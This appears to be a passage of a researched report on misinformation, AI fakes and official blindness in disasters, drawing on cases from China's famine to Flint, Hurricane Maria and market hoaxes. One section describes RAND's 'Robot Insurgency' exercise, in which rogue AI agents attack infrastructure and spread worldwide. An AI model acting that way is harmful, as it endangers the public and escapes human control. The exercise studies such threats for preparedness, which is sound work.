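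Warnings about what such fakes might do are much more common than evidence of what they have done. The Jamaican minister's appeal was a warning, as was the statement in SBS's article that fakes can distort people's sense of the scale of a disaster. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) asserts that rumours are slowing disaster relief, which is plausible, but its examples from the 2023 Maui wildfires mainly show what people claimed online. The delayed trains and the police visit to Wajima are stronger evidence, because in each case an organisation recorded what it did in response to a particular false report.

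After Hurricane Helene struck the United States in 2024, a false rumour spread that officials planned to seize a destroyed town and bulldoze the bodies. Threats against federal workers followed, so the workers paused their relief efforts, according to The Week's *Are climate conspiracy theories undermining disaster response?* A Forest Service official also said that people in need were refusing help because they believed such stories. Those people were in the disaster area and had seen the damage themselves, but they could not tell from it what the government intended.

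### What detection tools miss

Software that recognises AI-generated images may be of little help to a distant reader. Anlen and Wojciak, who work for WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video evidence, argue that much of it does not work on the images that matter. Developers built most detectors in response to faked faces, so the tools check for oddities such as unnatural skin, blinking or lip movements. Their confidence scores often drop sharply when a scene has no people in it.

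WITNESS runs a group of forensic experts who examine suspect footage for journalists and others. In June 2025 they analysed a video that appeared to show the bombing of Evin prison in Tehran, and several teams found that many of the most advanced detectors depend on having human subjects in the footage. The same limitation came up in July with a suspected fake of an explosion in Iran, and again with supposed protest footage from Georgia. Footage that combines a real scene with synthetic smoke or damage is even harder to assess.

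These are a few difficult cases that came to specialists, so we can't estimate an error rate from them. Anlen and Wojciak also cite research by Sarah Barrington and Hany Farid at the University of California, Berkeley, who found that even high-performing systems had difficulty distinguishing real explosion videos from generated ones. Detection improved greatly when the researchers trained a classifier only on explosions and combined it with a model of the physics. Anlen and Wojciak doubt that anyone can build a separate detector for every kind of disaster.

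The likelihood ratio shows how useful a weak detector is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector flags 90 per cent of fake faces and 5 per cent of real ones. A flag has a ratio of 18. If the same tool flags 60 per cent of fake damage scenes and 40 per cent of real ones, the ratio is only 1.5. Out of 1,000 clips from a disaster, of which 100 are fake, it would flag 60 fakes and 360 genuine clips. An official who threw out everything it flagged would discard six genuine clips for every fake one. Digital Trends similarly points out that viewers who assume every clip is fake also lose the genuine eyewitness evidence.

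Watermarks are more reliable when they are present. la diaria reports that Google's Gemini found an invisible watermark in a picture of a ruined building supposedly in the Venezuelan city of Acarigua, which is strong evidence that the picture was synthetic. The absence of a watermark proves much less. Chan and Sobhan note that third-party tools easily remove the visible logo that Sora puts on its videos, and some generators may add no mark at all.

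The typical evidence of a power cut is a photograph of an unlit street, with no faces and little else for a detector to examine. A person can also fake it without AI by reposting a photograph of the same street from an earlier outage. A detector will find nothing wrong with that photograph, because it is real and only the date is false. The way to catch a fake is to find out who first posted the picture, and where and when it was taken. Investigators took this approach with false flood videos from Indonesia, which anlen and Wojciak say they exposed through context and open-source research.

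## What national officials know and how they have been misled

National officials seldom have to judge a stranger's photograph to learn that a town has lost power. The electricity company usually knows within minutes, and in many countries the law requires it to tell the government. As long as the company's report is accurate, officials can ignore the noise. A false report from the company is dangerous because officials may have no quick way to discover that it is false.

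### What reaches the capital

Software in a utility's control room polls sensors and circuit breakers at substations every few seconds. Many household meters also send a last message as they lose power. Government officials don't normally see this data. In the United States, they receive a form from the utility instead. The utility must report the most serious incidents, such as a cyberattack that interrupts supply, to the Department of Energy within one hour. It has six hours if more than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour or longer.

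The department also has EAGLE-I, a monitoring system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that counts the customers without power in each county every 15 minutes. By 2022 it covered 92 per cent of customers in the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. It has no meters of its own and collects its figures from the outage maps that utilities publish, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *EAGLE-I Power Outage Data 2025* (2026).

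| Channel in the United States | How often or how soon | Whose data |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room screens | Every few seconds, inside the utility only | The utility's |
| Incident form | Within one or six hours | The utility's |
| EAGLE-I | Every 15 minutes | The utility's, from its public map |
| Violations of water standards | States report to the federal regulator every quarter | The water supplier's own tests |
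| Complaints | Whenever residents make them | The residents' |

Only the last row is independent of the supplier. A minister's staff may compare the form with EAGLE-I and find that they agree, but both use the same company's figures. An intruder who altered the company's outage map would also alter the federal count.

Data reported honestly also have gaps. In 2022, EAGLE-I did not cover 8 per cent of customers. A town with 20,000 customers could lose power for three days without reaching the reporting threshold of 50,000 customers, although the utility would usually still have to report a known attack.

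No control room monitors a country's food supply, so governments learn of shortages from prices, harvest estimates and local administrators. A government that has abolished the grain market has no useful prices.

### Harvest reports and China's famine

In 1958, Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China quickly and move its farmers into communes. Here too, local administrators supplied the harvest estimates. Their superiors judged them by the harvests they reported and passed the figures on to Beijing. The famine that followed killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, mostly in the countryside, according to estimates collected in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). Villagers knew about the famine directly, because the communal kitchens where they ate had served large meals and then suddenly ran out of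 food. Some of them took unripe crops from the fields.

Reported harvests grew during 1958. In June, officials of a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes a hectare. By September, a claim for rice in Guangdong had reached about 450 tonnes a hectare, compared with around ten for a very good modern crop. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) compares the 1958 reports of 22 provinces with their real harvests. Jilin, the most accurate, overstated its output by 13 per cent, and Shandong by 308 per cent. Together, the provinces claimed about 417 million tonnes and harvested about 186 million.

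In *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, He and Wu (2025) trace the exaggeration partly to fear. In 1957 and 1958 the Communist Party branded nearly half a million people "rightists", many of them government employees who had criticised its policies. Comparing about 1,400 counties, He and Wu find that officials exaggerated more in counties with more purge victims, and that more people there later died in the famine. Since these counties may differ in other ways, they also looked at places that the Party's army happened to capture later in the civil war. These places had more purge victims and more famine deaths.

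Leaders in Beijing discounted the harvest figures they received, but not by enough. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for local exaggeration and estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes, or 375 million in the worst case. The actual harvest was about 200 million. Argentines corrected their government's inflation rate much more successfully, but they could measure the bias against rival indices and the prices they paid themselves. The leaders in Beijing had no second set of figures to check against, although one may have existed. Xue Muqiao, the former head of the national statistics bureau, had advised provincial directors to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the genuine numbers in case the central government asked for them.

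The leaders then acted on the surplus they thought they had. Farmers planted less grain at Mao's suggestion, and the sown area fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. China exported 4.16 million tonnes of grain in 1959, a record for the 1950s and 1960s. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 4 million people died of the famine that year and about 10 million in 1960.

Nobody can look up what Mao knew, so Fan and colleagues infer it from the movement of grain. Beijing decided how much each province had to send elsewhere. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to villages. If Beijing knew where harvests had failed, it should have taken less from those provinces, and if provincial officials knew, they should have sold more back. The test is a regression:

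y_it = α + Σ_s β_s (famine_it × I_s) + γX_it + δ_i + θ_t + ε_it

Here y_it is the grain that province i sent out, or sold back, in year t, relative to its average for 1955–57. In the simplest version, famine_it is how far the harvest fell below its 1955–57 average. I_s is 1 in year s and 0 in other years, and X_it holds controls such as population and rainfall. δ_i and θ_t absorb fixed differences between provinces and between years, and ε_it is the error. β_s is the response to a bad harvest in year s, which the table gives in tonnes per 100 tonnes of shortfall.

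| Year | Change in grain sent out of the province | Change in grain sold back to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1958 | −3 (not significant) | +13 |
| 1959 | +4 (not significant) | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 (not significant) | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

Beijing eased its demands on provinces with poor harvests in the flood years of 1954 and 1956, and again in 1961. Fan and colleagues could detect no such allowance in 1959 and 1960, the worst years of the famine, though provincial officials were selling extra grain back throughout both years. The finding about these sales is a little less solid than the one about Beijing, because two of the 12 estimates for 1959 and 1960 are not statistically significant when Fan and colleagues measure the famine by deaths or by the number of surviving children instead of by harvests.

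Meng and colleagues propose an explanation that does not require anyone to have lied. They calculate that in 1959, after the state had taken its share, the countryside still had about 2,330 calories per person per day. That is nearly three times the 804 they consider enough to prevent mass deaths, so the food must have been very unevenly spread. They blame quotas that were set in advance from past harvests and took a larger share from more productive regions.

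Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone needs 200 kg of grain a year. The government expects a fertile region to grow 400 kg a head and a poor region of equal population to grow 250, so it sets quotas of 200 and 50 kg a head. Both harvests then fall by a fifth, to 320 and 200. After delivering their quotas, people in the fertile region have 120 kg each and people in the poor region have 150. The fertile region goes hungrier, although the two regions together grow more than enough to feed everyone. Real death rates followed this unusual pattern and were higher in provinces that grew more grain per head.

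Meng and colleagues estimate that these quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths. They distrusted the harvest figures of the time, so they estimated production from weather, soil and other data that officials had less reason to falsify. Their estimate is therefore not the share of deaths due to false reports.

The two explanations overlap. Fan and colleagues object that the quotas had not always been rigid, since after the 1954 floods the government cut procurement in Hubei province from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent grain in. They conclude that Beijing did not adjust the quotas in 1959 because it did not know how bad the harvest was. Meng and colleagues agree that poor communication prevented an adjustment, but they attribute it to a weak state as well as to political tension. Neither team estimates how many lives accurate reports would have saved.

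A more basic objection is that Beijing knew about the shortages. *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Zhou, 2016) describes a telephone report of 25 April 1958 from the General Office of the Party's Central Committee. It recorded severe food shortages and starvation in 16 provinces and regions, with about 1.3 million people in Anhui without food supplies. Zhou argues that the campaign's failure was soon evident and that the leadership deliberately ignored it.

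The report predates the 1958 harvest and the most exaggerated claims about it, so it cannot show what Beijing believed a year later. But Fan and colleagues write that a few local officials reported shortages in 1959 too. Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and some months later the officials replied that the problem was under control. The leaders seem to have heard about hunger, but the national harvest figure let them treat it as a local problem. It is harder to believe that they understood its scale and still chose to plant less grain.

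Beijing eventually learned the truth by other routes. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders stopped refugees from leaving, and Mao learned of the disaster only on 24 October 1960. He then sent colleagues to the provinces and asked his bodyguards to report on their home villages. Liu Shaoqi, the Party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province of Hunan in early 1961. China imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain that year. Fan and colleagues date the national relief effort from 1961, and Meng and colleagues date the first systematic response to the summer of 1960, but most of the victims had died before either date.

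### Flint, April 2014 to October 2015

Residents of Flint, Michigan, could complain far more freely than Chinese villagers, and they did so for nearly 18 months. On 25 April 2014 the city, then under a state-appointed emergency manager, switched from treated Detroit water to the Flint River to save money. State regulators did not require treatment to prevent corrosion, and the water began to dissolve iron and lead from the pipes. The iron turned the water orange or brown in many homes. People also complained of the smell and of rashes, and some took bottles of discoloured water to public meetings. In October 2014 General Motors stopped using the water at its Flint engine plant because it was rusting parts.

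None of them could see or smell the lead. They knew from experience that something was wrong with the water, but officials could answer that it was unpleasant and still safe, and had test results to support this.

American rules required action if more than a tenth of sampled homes had over 15 parts of lead per billion. Flint's official figure, the level that nine-tenths of samples did not exceed, was 6 in the second half of 2014 and 11 in the first half of 2015. For the second figure, the city had collected 71 samples, and the state had it drop two high ones on technical grounds. One came from the home of LeeAnne Walters, where the city had measured 104 parts per billion. If eight of the 71 were high, dropping two would cut the share from 11.3 per cent to 8.7 per cent, which is within the limit. The city had also told residents to run their taps the night before taking a sample, which tends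 to lower the reading.

The federal government had a warning by June 2015. Miguel Del Toral, a water specialist at the Environmental Protection Agency, wrote a memo about the high readings and the missing corrosion treatment. When the mayor asked about it, the agency's regional head replied that the memo was a preliminary draft and it was too early to draw conclusions. In July a spokesman for the state's environmental regulator said that people worried about lead could relax.

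Two studies then challenged the official results. A team led by Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, sent sampling kits to residents and had results from about 250 homes by early September. A tenth of the samples contained roughly 25 parts per billion of lead or more. The residents had volunteered, so worried households may have been overrepresented. The state dismissed the findings.

On 24 September Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at a Flint hospital, presented an analysis of children's blood tests from before and after the change of water. In the version she and her colleagues later published, the share of children under five with at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood rose from 2.4 to 4.9 per cent. In the neighbourhoods with the most lead in the water, it rose from 4.0 to 10.6 per cent. Outside the city, where the water had not changed, there was no statistically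 significant increase. The analysis covered about 740 Flint children in each period, so the overall rise was from roughly 18 children to 36. A rise that small is easy to miss or explain away. Staff at the state health department had already noticed higher lead levels in the summer of 2014, and one internal analysis had attributed them to the season.

State officials also disputed Hanna-Attisha's results at first. Within about a week they had reanalysed their own records, found a similar pattern and accepted her findings. On 8 October the governor announced that Flint would return to Detroit's water, and the city switched back on 16 October. A later study by the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that a young child's risk of a high blood lead level was 46 per cent greater after the switch to river water than before it.

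The blood study seems to have succeeded where the complaints had failed because the state could check it against its own data. Officials had been able to dismiss a bottle of brown water as one household's problem and the Virginia Tech samples as the work of outsiders, but they could not easily dismiss their own department's records.

### Whether outsiders could do the same

In both cases the false account came from inside the official channel and benefited the people who passed it on. A county official was safer reporting a record harvest than a poor one. A regulator who reported that Flint's water met the standard did not have to explain the missing treatment. The true reports were not hard to find among fabricated ones, and in Flint they were not hard to send. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether noise can fool a government, but they show that officials can fail to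 learn what every resident knows.

A calculation with invented numbers suggests when noise from outside would matter. An official thinks a town is as likely to have power as not, and checks the utility's feed. The feed reads "normal" in 99 per cent of cases when the town has power and in 5 per cent of real outages. If it reports an outage, her odds of an outage rise from even to 95 to 1, and she can ignore the posts, however many there are. If it reads "normal", the odds fall to about 1 to 20.

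Suppose the feed wrongly shows no outage and three residents complain independently. If each complaint is ten times more likely in a real outage than without one, together they multiply the official's odds of an outage by 1,000, to about 50 to 1, which is enough to outweigh the feed. But if fabricated complaints are so common that each complaint is only 1.5 times more likely in a real outage, three of them multiply the odds by about 3.4. The official then sees a 15 per cent chance of an outage and will probably believe the utility.

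Noise alone does little to mislead an official who has accurate data, but it is much more effective when the data are already false. An outsider who wanted to hide an outage would need the utility to be mistaken or dishonest, or would have to break into its systems, as the attackers did in Ukraine in 2015.

The calculation also assumes that the official wants to know the truth, but an official who would rather not know needs only an excuse. Flint's regulators could point to test results. Today, regulators in their position could also claim that pictures of brown water were AI-generated, and some might really be fake. Being able to dismiss real evidence this way is known as the liar's dividend, and it would have been useful to Flint's regulators because they already had a reason to dismiss the complaints. In none of the cases described so far did outside noise, without such a motive or a false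 official figure, keep a government from believing in a real outage.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises

Exercises could test this more safely than a disaster, and one series nearly does. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency" that RAND, an American research organisation, held over two months from spring 2025. Each run was a two-hour discussion among players acting as senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, a briefer told them that a huge cyberattack had hit robots, drones, driverless vehicles and the control systems of infrastructure such as water and power. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, but nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried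 out the attack and were spreading through digital systems worldwide.

In every run, what the players wanted to do depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They could not mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. They agreed on some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

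The players learned from their briefing that the water and power systems had been attacked, so the exercise does not test concealment. To test it, an exercise could give players a utility feed that reads "normal", a stack of complaints and a warning that many of the complaints are fabricated, and then record how long they take to act. Smith and colleagues do note that the government would depend on the owners and operators of affected networks for information about an AI's behaviour. In one run, players also warned that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet system that they would need to coordinate a response.

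Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 player positions across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The fourth run was the only one in which every player had government experience. Smith and colleagues also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, so the results are better evidence of what such people argue about than of what a real government would do.

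The discussions suggest that fabricated reports could more easily mislead officials about the cause of an outage than about whether it happened. Forged evidence pointing to China could delay cooperation against a rogue AI even if every official accepted that the power was off. It could instead lead officials to take the wrong action, since the players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

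## Relief agencies, markets and other regions

A government can order its own utilities to report an outage, but foreign donors, traders and neighbouring countries mostly cannot, so they depend on the news, published figures or what the affected government tells them. A trader who believes a false report loses his own money, often within minutes. If a relief agency or a foreign government ignores a true report, the people in the affected area suffer, and months may pass before anyone elsewhere notices.

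### Competing news and American disaster aid

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, and the American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm. The United States sent no relief. About a year earlier, in a week with less news, the networks had reported an Indian storm of similar size. Two days after that storm, the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released relief money.

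In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief* (2007), the economists Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether such pairs of cases were a coincidence. They collected data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. For each disaster, they recorded whether the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, usually the first American agency to respond, provided relief and whether the evening news covered it. About a fifth of the disasters received relief and about a tenth made the news.

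Worse disasters attract both more news coverage and more money, so comparing covered disasters with uncovered ones would prove little. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used the dates of the Olympic Games and a measure called news pressure, both of which affected coverage but had nothing to do with the disaster. News pressure is the number of minutes that a typical broadcast gave to its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On the day in 1995 when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, the top three items took up 16 and a half minutes of half-hour programmes.

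An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure lowered a disaster's chance of coverage by about 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by about 3. If news pressure affects relief only by reducing coverage, then coverage raises the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points (3 divided by 4). The fuller estimate, which also uses the Olympics and adjusts for the numbers killed and affected, is 68 points, with a standard error of 25. Using the Olympics alone gives about 110 points, which shows how rough these estimates are, since a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points.

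These estimates of how news coverage affects relief apply only to borderline disasters, which get on television only when little else is happening. A huge earthquake gets relief whether or not it is televised, and most small landslides get none either way. Over all disasters, coverage probably raises the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points.

Each extra minute of news pressure lowered the probability of relief by 0.0078, and each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of deaths raised it by 0.0442. News pressure differed by 9.77 minutes between the busiest and quietest periods, so a disaster in the busiest period had to cause e^(0.0078 × 9.77/0.0442), or 5.6, times as many deaths as one in the quietest to have the same chance of relief. During the Olympics, a disaster had to cause about three times as many.

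Big news might have distracted officials directly, in which case television would not be the cause. Eisensee and Strömberg tested this by excluding the four most politically charged Olympics, and then by excluding the one-third of each year's disasters that had the most competing news. The estimates stayed about the same size, though the second test left too few cases for a precise estimate. These results make distraction a less likely explanation but don't rule it out.

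The ambassador who declares a disaster lives in the country where it happened and does not need American television to learn of a storm. Eisensee and Strömberg could not establish why coverage matters, but they suggest that voters demand action, that politicians want good publicity, or that officials take coverage as a sign that Americans care. All three explanations can apply to officials who already knew about the disaster. Someone trying to prevent relief might therefore only need to keep an outage off the news, without making officials doubt that it was real, and a true story about something else does this as well as a false one. The government writers in Zhanggong relied on the same effect when they changed the subject.

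The networks covered around 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5 per cent of droughts, epidemics and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that 38,920 people would have to die in a food shortage to attract as much coverage as one death in a volcanic disaster, though the data include only 38 food shortages, so the last few digits are not reliable. American officials provided relief for 30 per cent of droughts and 21 per cent of earthquakes, so coverage alone did not determine their decisions.

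### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico, an American territory of about 3.3 million people, on 20 September 2017. It closed every airport and seaport on the island and left less than 12 per cent of the population with mobile service, according to FEMA (2018), the federal disaster agency. The Press Herald reports that FEMA officials conceded that for the first 72 hours they had little understanding of what was happening across the island. Axios' *FEMA report concludes agency wasn't prepared for Hurricane Maria* (2018) describes a week of chaos in which the agency had little information about the condition of infrastructure. News reports called the agency "uninformed", and FEMA responded in its *2017 Hurricane After-Action Report* (2025) that the disaster had destroyed communications. Because so little information was getting out, FEMA would have struggled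 to assess the damage even without false reports.

FEMA would have struggled to respond to Hurricane Maria even with perfect information. It had emptied its Puerto Rico warehouse to respond to Hurricane Irma earlier in the month, and it was still dealing with Irma in Florida and Hurricane Harvey in Texas. Schwartz reports in *FEMA Report Acknowledges Failures in Puerto Rico Disaster Response* that the agency had 695 generators in stock when Maria hit and only 31 on the island three days later. It eventually installed more than 2,000.

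The power cut lasted so long that soon nobody could dispute it, but the number of deaths remained open to dispute. By December the official count stood at 64. The island's Institute of Forensic Sciences had to confirm every disaster death, so either the body went to San Juan or an examiner travelled to the town. The count was also less likely to include a person whose breathing machine stopped in November than someone killed by a falling tree on the first day. George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* found that doctors had little training in certifying disaster deaths, and that some avoided mentioning the hurricane because they thought the judgement subjective or feared liability. The university's researchers also interviewed 22 local leaders, including mayors, police officers and funeral directors, who believed the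 true toll was much higher. Each leader knew about a town or a parish, and only the government could compile a total for the island.

The government stopped publishing mortality data in December. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, describe asking for the data, being refused, and going from door to door instead. In January and February 2018 their interviewers visited 3,299 randomly chosen households, in areas that ranged from the centres of cities to remote hills, and asked who had lived there during 2017 and who had died. In the 102 days up to the end of December, the average household had gone 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile coverage. In the most remote areas, 83 per cent had had no electricity at all. The survey produced the death toll as follows:

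1. The households had 9,522 members, of whom 18 died before the hurricane and 38 in the 102 days after it. As an annual rate, that is 38/((9,522 − 18) × 102/365), or 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people.
2. The official rate for the same months of 2016 was about 8.8 per 1,000.
3. The difference is about 5.5 per 1,000 a year. Applied to roughly 3 million people for 102 days, it gives 4,645 excess deaths.

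At the 2016 rate, about 23 people in these households would have died after the hurricane. The survey counted 38, so the estimate depends on about 15 additional deaths. By chance alone, a count of 38 can easily be 12 too high or too low (1.96 × √38), and each death in the sample represents about 320 on the island. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from 793 to 8,498. The Harvard FXB Center (2018) explained in answers to questions about the survey that only a larger sample could have narrowed this interval. Halving its width would have required about 13,000 households.

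The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that nobody can plausibly multiply 15 deaths into 4,645. A random sample permits that multiplication, and the small number of deaths makes the result imprecise but not invalid. Cato had a stronger case against newspapers that reported 4,645 as an exact count, but even the bottom of the interval is 12 times the official figure. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, because no one was left to answer the door, and a rough correction for this raised the estimate to 5,740.

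The governor had meanwhile commissioned George Washington University to estimate the toll from death records. Its researchers used the pattern of deaths since 2010 to predict how many people would have died without the hurricane, and compared this with the deaths the island registered. They estimated 2,975 excess deaths. On 28 August 2018, 342 days after landfall, the governor made this the official toll, as Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018) reports.

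| Source | Period | Deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official count, December 2017 | From landfall | 64 | |
| Kishore and colleagues | 20 September to 31 December 2017 | 4,645 | 793–8,498 |
| Kishore and colleagues, adjusted | 20 September to 31 December 2017 | 5,740 | 1,506–9,889 |
| George Washington University | September 2017 to February 2018 | 2,975 | 2,658–3,290 |

The figure of 2,975 is less certain than its narrow interval suggests, because it depends on how many people had left. The university estimated that the population fell by about 8 per cent in five months. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so the more people had left, the higher the excess. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* makes a simpler comparison, between 18,510 deaths in the period after the hurricane and 16,860 in the same period a year earlier,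 a rise of 1,650. If the population had been 8 per cent smaller throughout, about 15,500 deaths would have been normal and the excess would be about 3,000. That overstates the excess, because people left gradually and those who left were mostly young. Cato's estimate of about 1,100 is the lowest of these, and it is still far above 64.

Officials far from Puerto Rico used the low death count. President Donald Trump visited the island on 3 October 2017, when the count was 16, and contrasted that number with the thousands who had died in Hurricane Katrina, which he called a real catastrophe. A year later he denied that 3,000 people had died in Puerto Rico and said that Democrats had produced the number to make him look bad.

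Puerto Rico received less federal help than Texas and Florida, and received it later.

| | Harvey, Texas | Irma, Florida | Maria, Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA payments to survivors, first 9 days | nearly $100 million | nearly $100 million | just over $6 million |
| Federal staff after 9 days | 30,000 | 16,200 | 10,000 |
| Peak federal staff in first 180 days | 31,000 | 40,000 | 19,000 |

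The peak staffing figures come from the University of Michigan's *Less hurricane aid, slower response to Puerto Rico than to Texas, Florida*. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the federal government, because Texas and Florida have many times more people, and islands are harder to reach. Congress also passed its first $15.25 billion for Harvey and Irma before Maria formed. But storm damage cost about as much in Puerto Rico as in Texas, and many more people died in Puerto Rico.

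Ignorance explains part of the slow federal response in the first week. FEMA didn't know which roads were open or which hospitals had fuel, and it did not have 2,000 generators to send. But ignorance cannot explain the following months, when everybody in Washington knew that most of the island had no electricity. Willison, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *How do you solve a problem like Maria?* that politics explains the rest. They note that the United States had moved more people to Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, and faster, although Haiti was a harder place to work. They also analysed more than 800 statements in Congress about the three hurricanes. Members of both parties spoke for Texas and Florida at similar rates, but Republicans took part at least 30 per cent less in the debates about Puerto Rico, which has no vote in Congress. The members who spoke mostly represented places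 that faced disasters themselves or had many Puerto Rican residents.

Speeches are indirect evidence of why aid was slow, particularly since FEMA, not Congress, decides where its staff go. Willison and colleagues also suggest that thousands of deaths may not be enough to bring members of Congress into such debates. Their study ends six months after landfall, when the official count was still 64. Journalists and academics had already estimated more than 1,000 deaths, but a member of Congress who wanted to believe that the emergency was under control could quote the official count. Ignorance about the deaths may partly explain members' priorities, and nobody has measured how much a true count would have changed them.

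Most of those who died were old or poor. George Washington University's *Poor and Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced a Persistent Risk of Dying* (2018) reports that the risk of death rose across the island for the first two months and stayed high longest in the poorest areas. In the household survey, relatives blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care, so at least some of these deaths happened late enough that faster help could have prevented them.

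### A genuine photograph from Gaza

If public attention affects relief, discrediting a true picture could do harm even when aid workers know it is real. On 2 August 2025 a photographer for the news agency AFP photographed Mariam Dawwas, a severely underweight nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. When people on X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, where the picture came from, it wrongly identified the girl as Amal Hussain, a Yemeni child whom newspapers had photographed in 2018. Users then accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the picture, of spreading disinformation. A later reply from Grok included an acknowledgement of the mistake, but the chatbot gave the same wrong answer the next day.

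The chatbot's answer was plausible to anyone outside Gaza, because a real photograph of a starving girl in Yemen existed and old pictures do recirculate with false captions. No one had fabricated anything. Readers had turned to the chatbot because they couldn't ask Mariam's mother, who could have corrected the answer at once.

Most relief agencies rely on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), rather than photographs, to decide whether there is a famine. UN agencies and aid organisations run the system jointly. On 22 August 2025 the IPC concluded, with what it calls reasonable evidence, that there was a famine in the governorate that includes Gaza City, and that more than half a million people in the Gaza Strip faced catastrophic hunger.

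Israel's foreign ministry rejected the finding, saying that there was no famine in Gaza and that the report relied on data from Hamas. Israeli officials also accused the IPC of lowering its threshold. The better-known rule requires 30 per cent of children to be acutely malnourished by weight for height, whereas the Gaza finding used a threshold of 15 per cent, measured by arm circumference. The officials also said that too few people had died of hunger to meet the famine standard. The IPC replied that the arm measurement was an established part of its method that it had used elsewhere, and its reviewers judged that many deaths had gone unrecorded. In December, after a ceasefire had let in more food, the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

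This was a dispute about survey data and definitions, and no photograph could have settled it. There is no evidence that the chatbot's mistake changed any agency's decision. The agencies already had staff in Gaza, but they lacked permission and safe routes to bring in enough food. The mistake mattered, if at all, to the foreign voters whose attention influences governments.

### How long a hoax moves a market

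Financial markets react quickly to false reports and usually recover quickly. At 13:07 New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1 per cent, losing some $136 billion in value. Oxley, in *How AI hoaxes could move markets*, puts the loss at "hundreds of billions", which is on the high side. Prices recovered within about six minutes.

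On 22 May 2023, accounts with paid verification badges, including one whose name resembled Bloomberg's, spread an apparently AI-generated picture of smoke rising beside the Pentagon. The S&P 500 fell by 0.2 or 0.3 per cent, depending on the starting point used, between 10:06 and about 10:10, and recovered a few minutes later. Traders had worked out the truth before the local fire department published its denial at about 10:27.

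Reporters were inside the White House during the 2013 hoax, and thousands of people could see the Pentagon from their desks or cars during the 2023 hoax. Their direct experience overcame the noise because they had working phones, and because traders who learned the truth early could profit by buying before prices recovered. A town in the second day of a blackout has no such witnesses online, and few people can profit from learning quickly whether it has power.

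A false report about someone's intentions can last longer, because almost nobody can check it. On the morning of 7 April 2025, with shares falling because of new American tariffs, posts on X claimed that the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause. The claim seems to have begun with a misreading of a television interview. CNBC repeated it and Reuters passed it on. In the first hour of trading, the S&P 500 went from a 4.7 per cent loss to a 3.4 per cent gain, a swing worth more than $2 trillion. The White House then called the report fake news and most of the gain disappeared, though Trump did announce a 90-day pause two days later.

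Trades stand even after prices recover. In 2013, investors with orders to sell automatically at a certain price sold near the bottom, and the buyers made a profit minutes later. The losses fall on people who chose to be in the market, but some of them may not have read the false report. Oxley imagines further hoaxes of this kind, such as a picture of a dangerous fault on an airliner, and suggests that decision-makers check before they react. A pension fund can follow that advice more easily than a trader whose competitors act in milliseconds.

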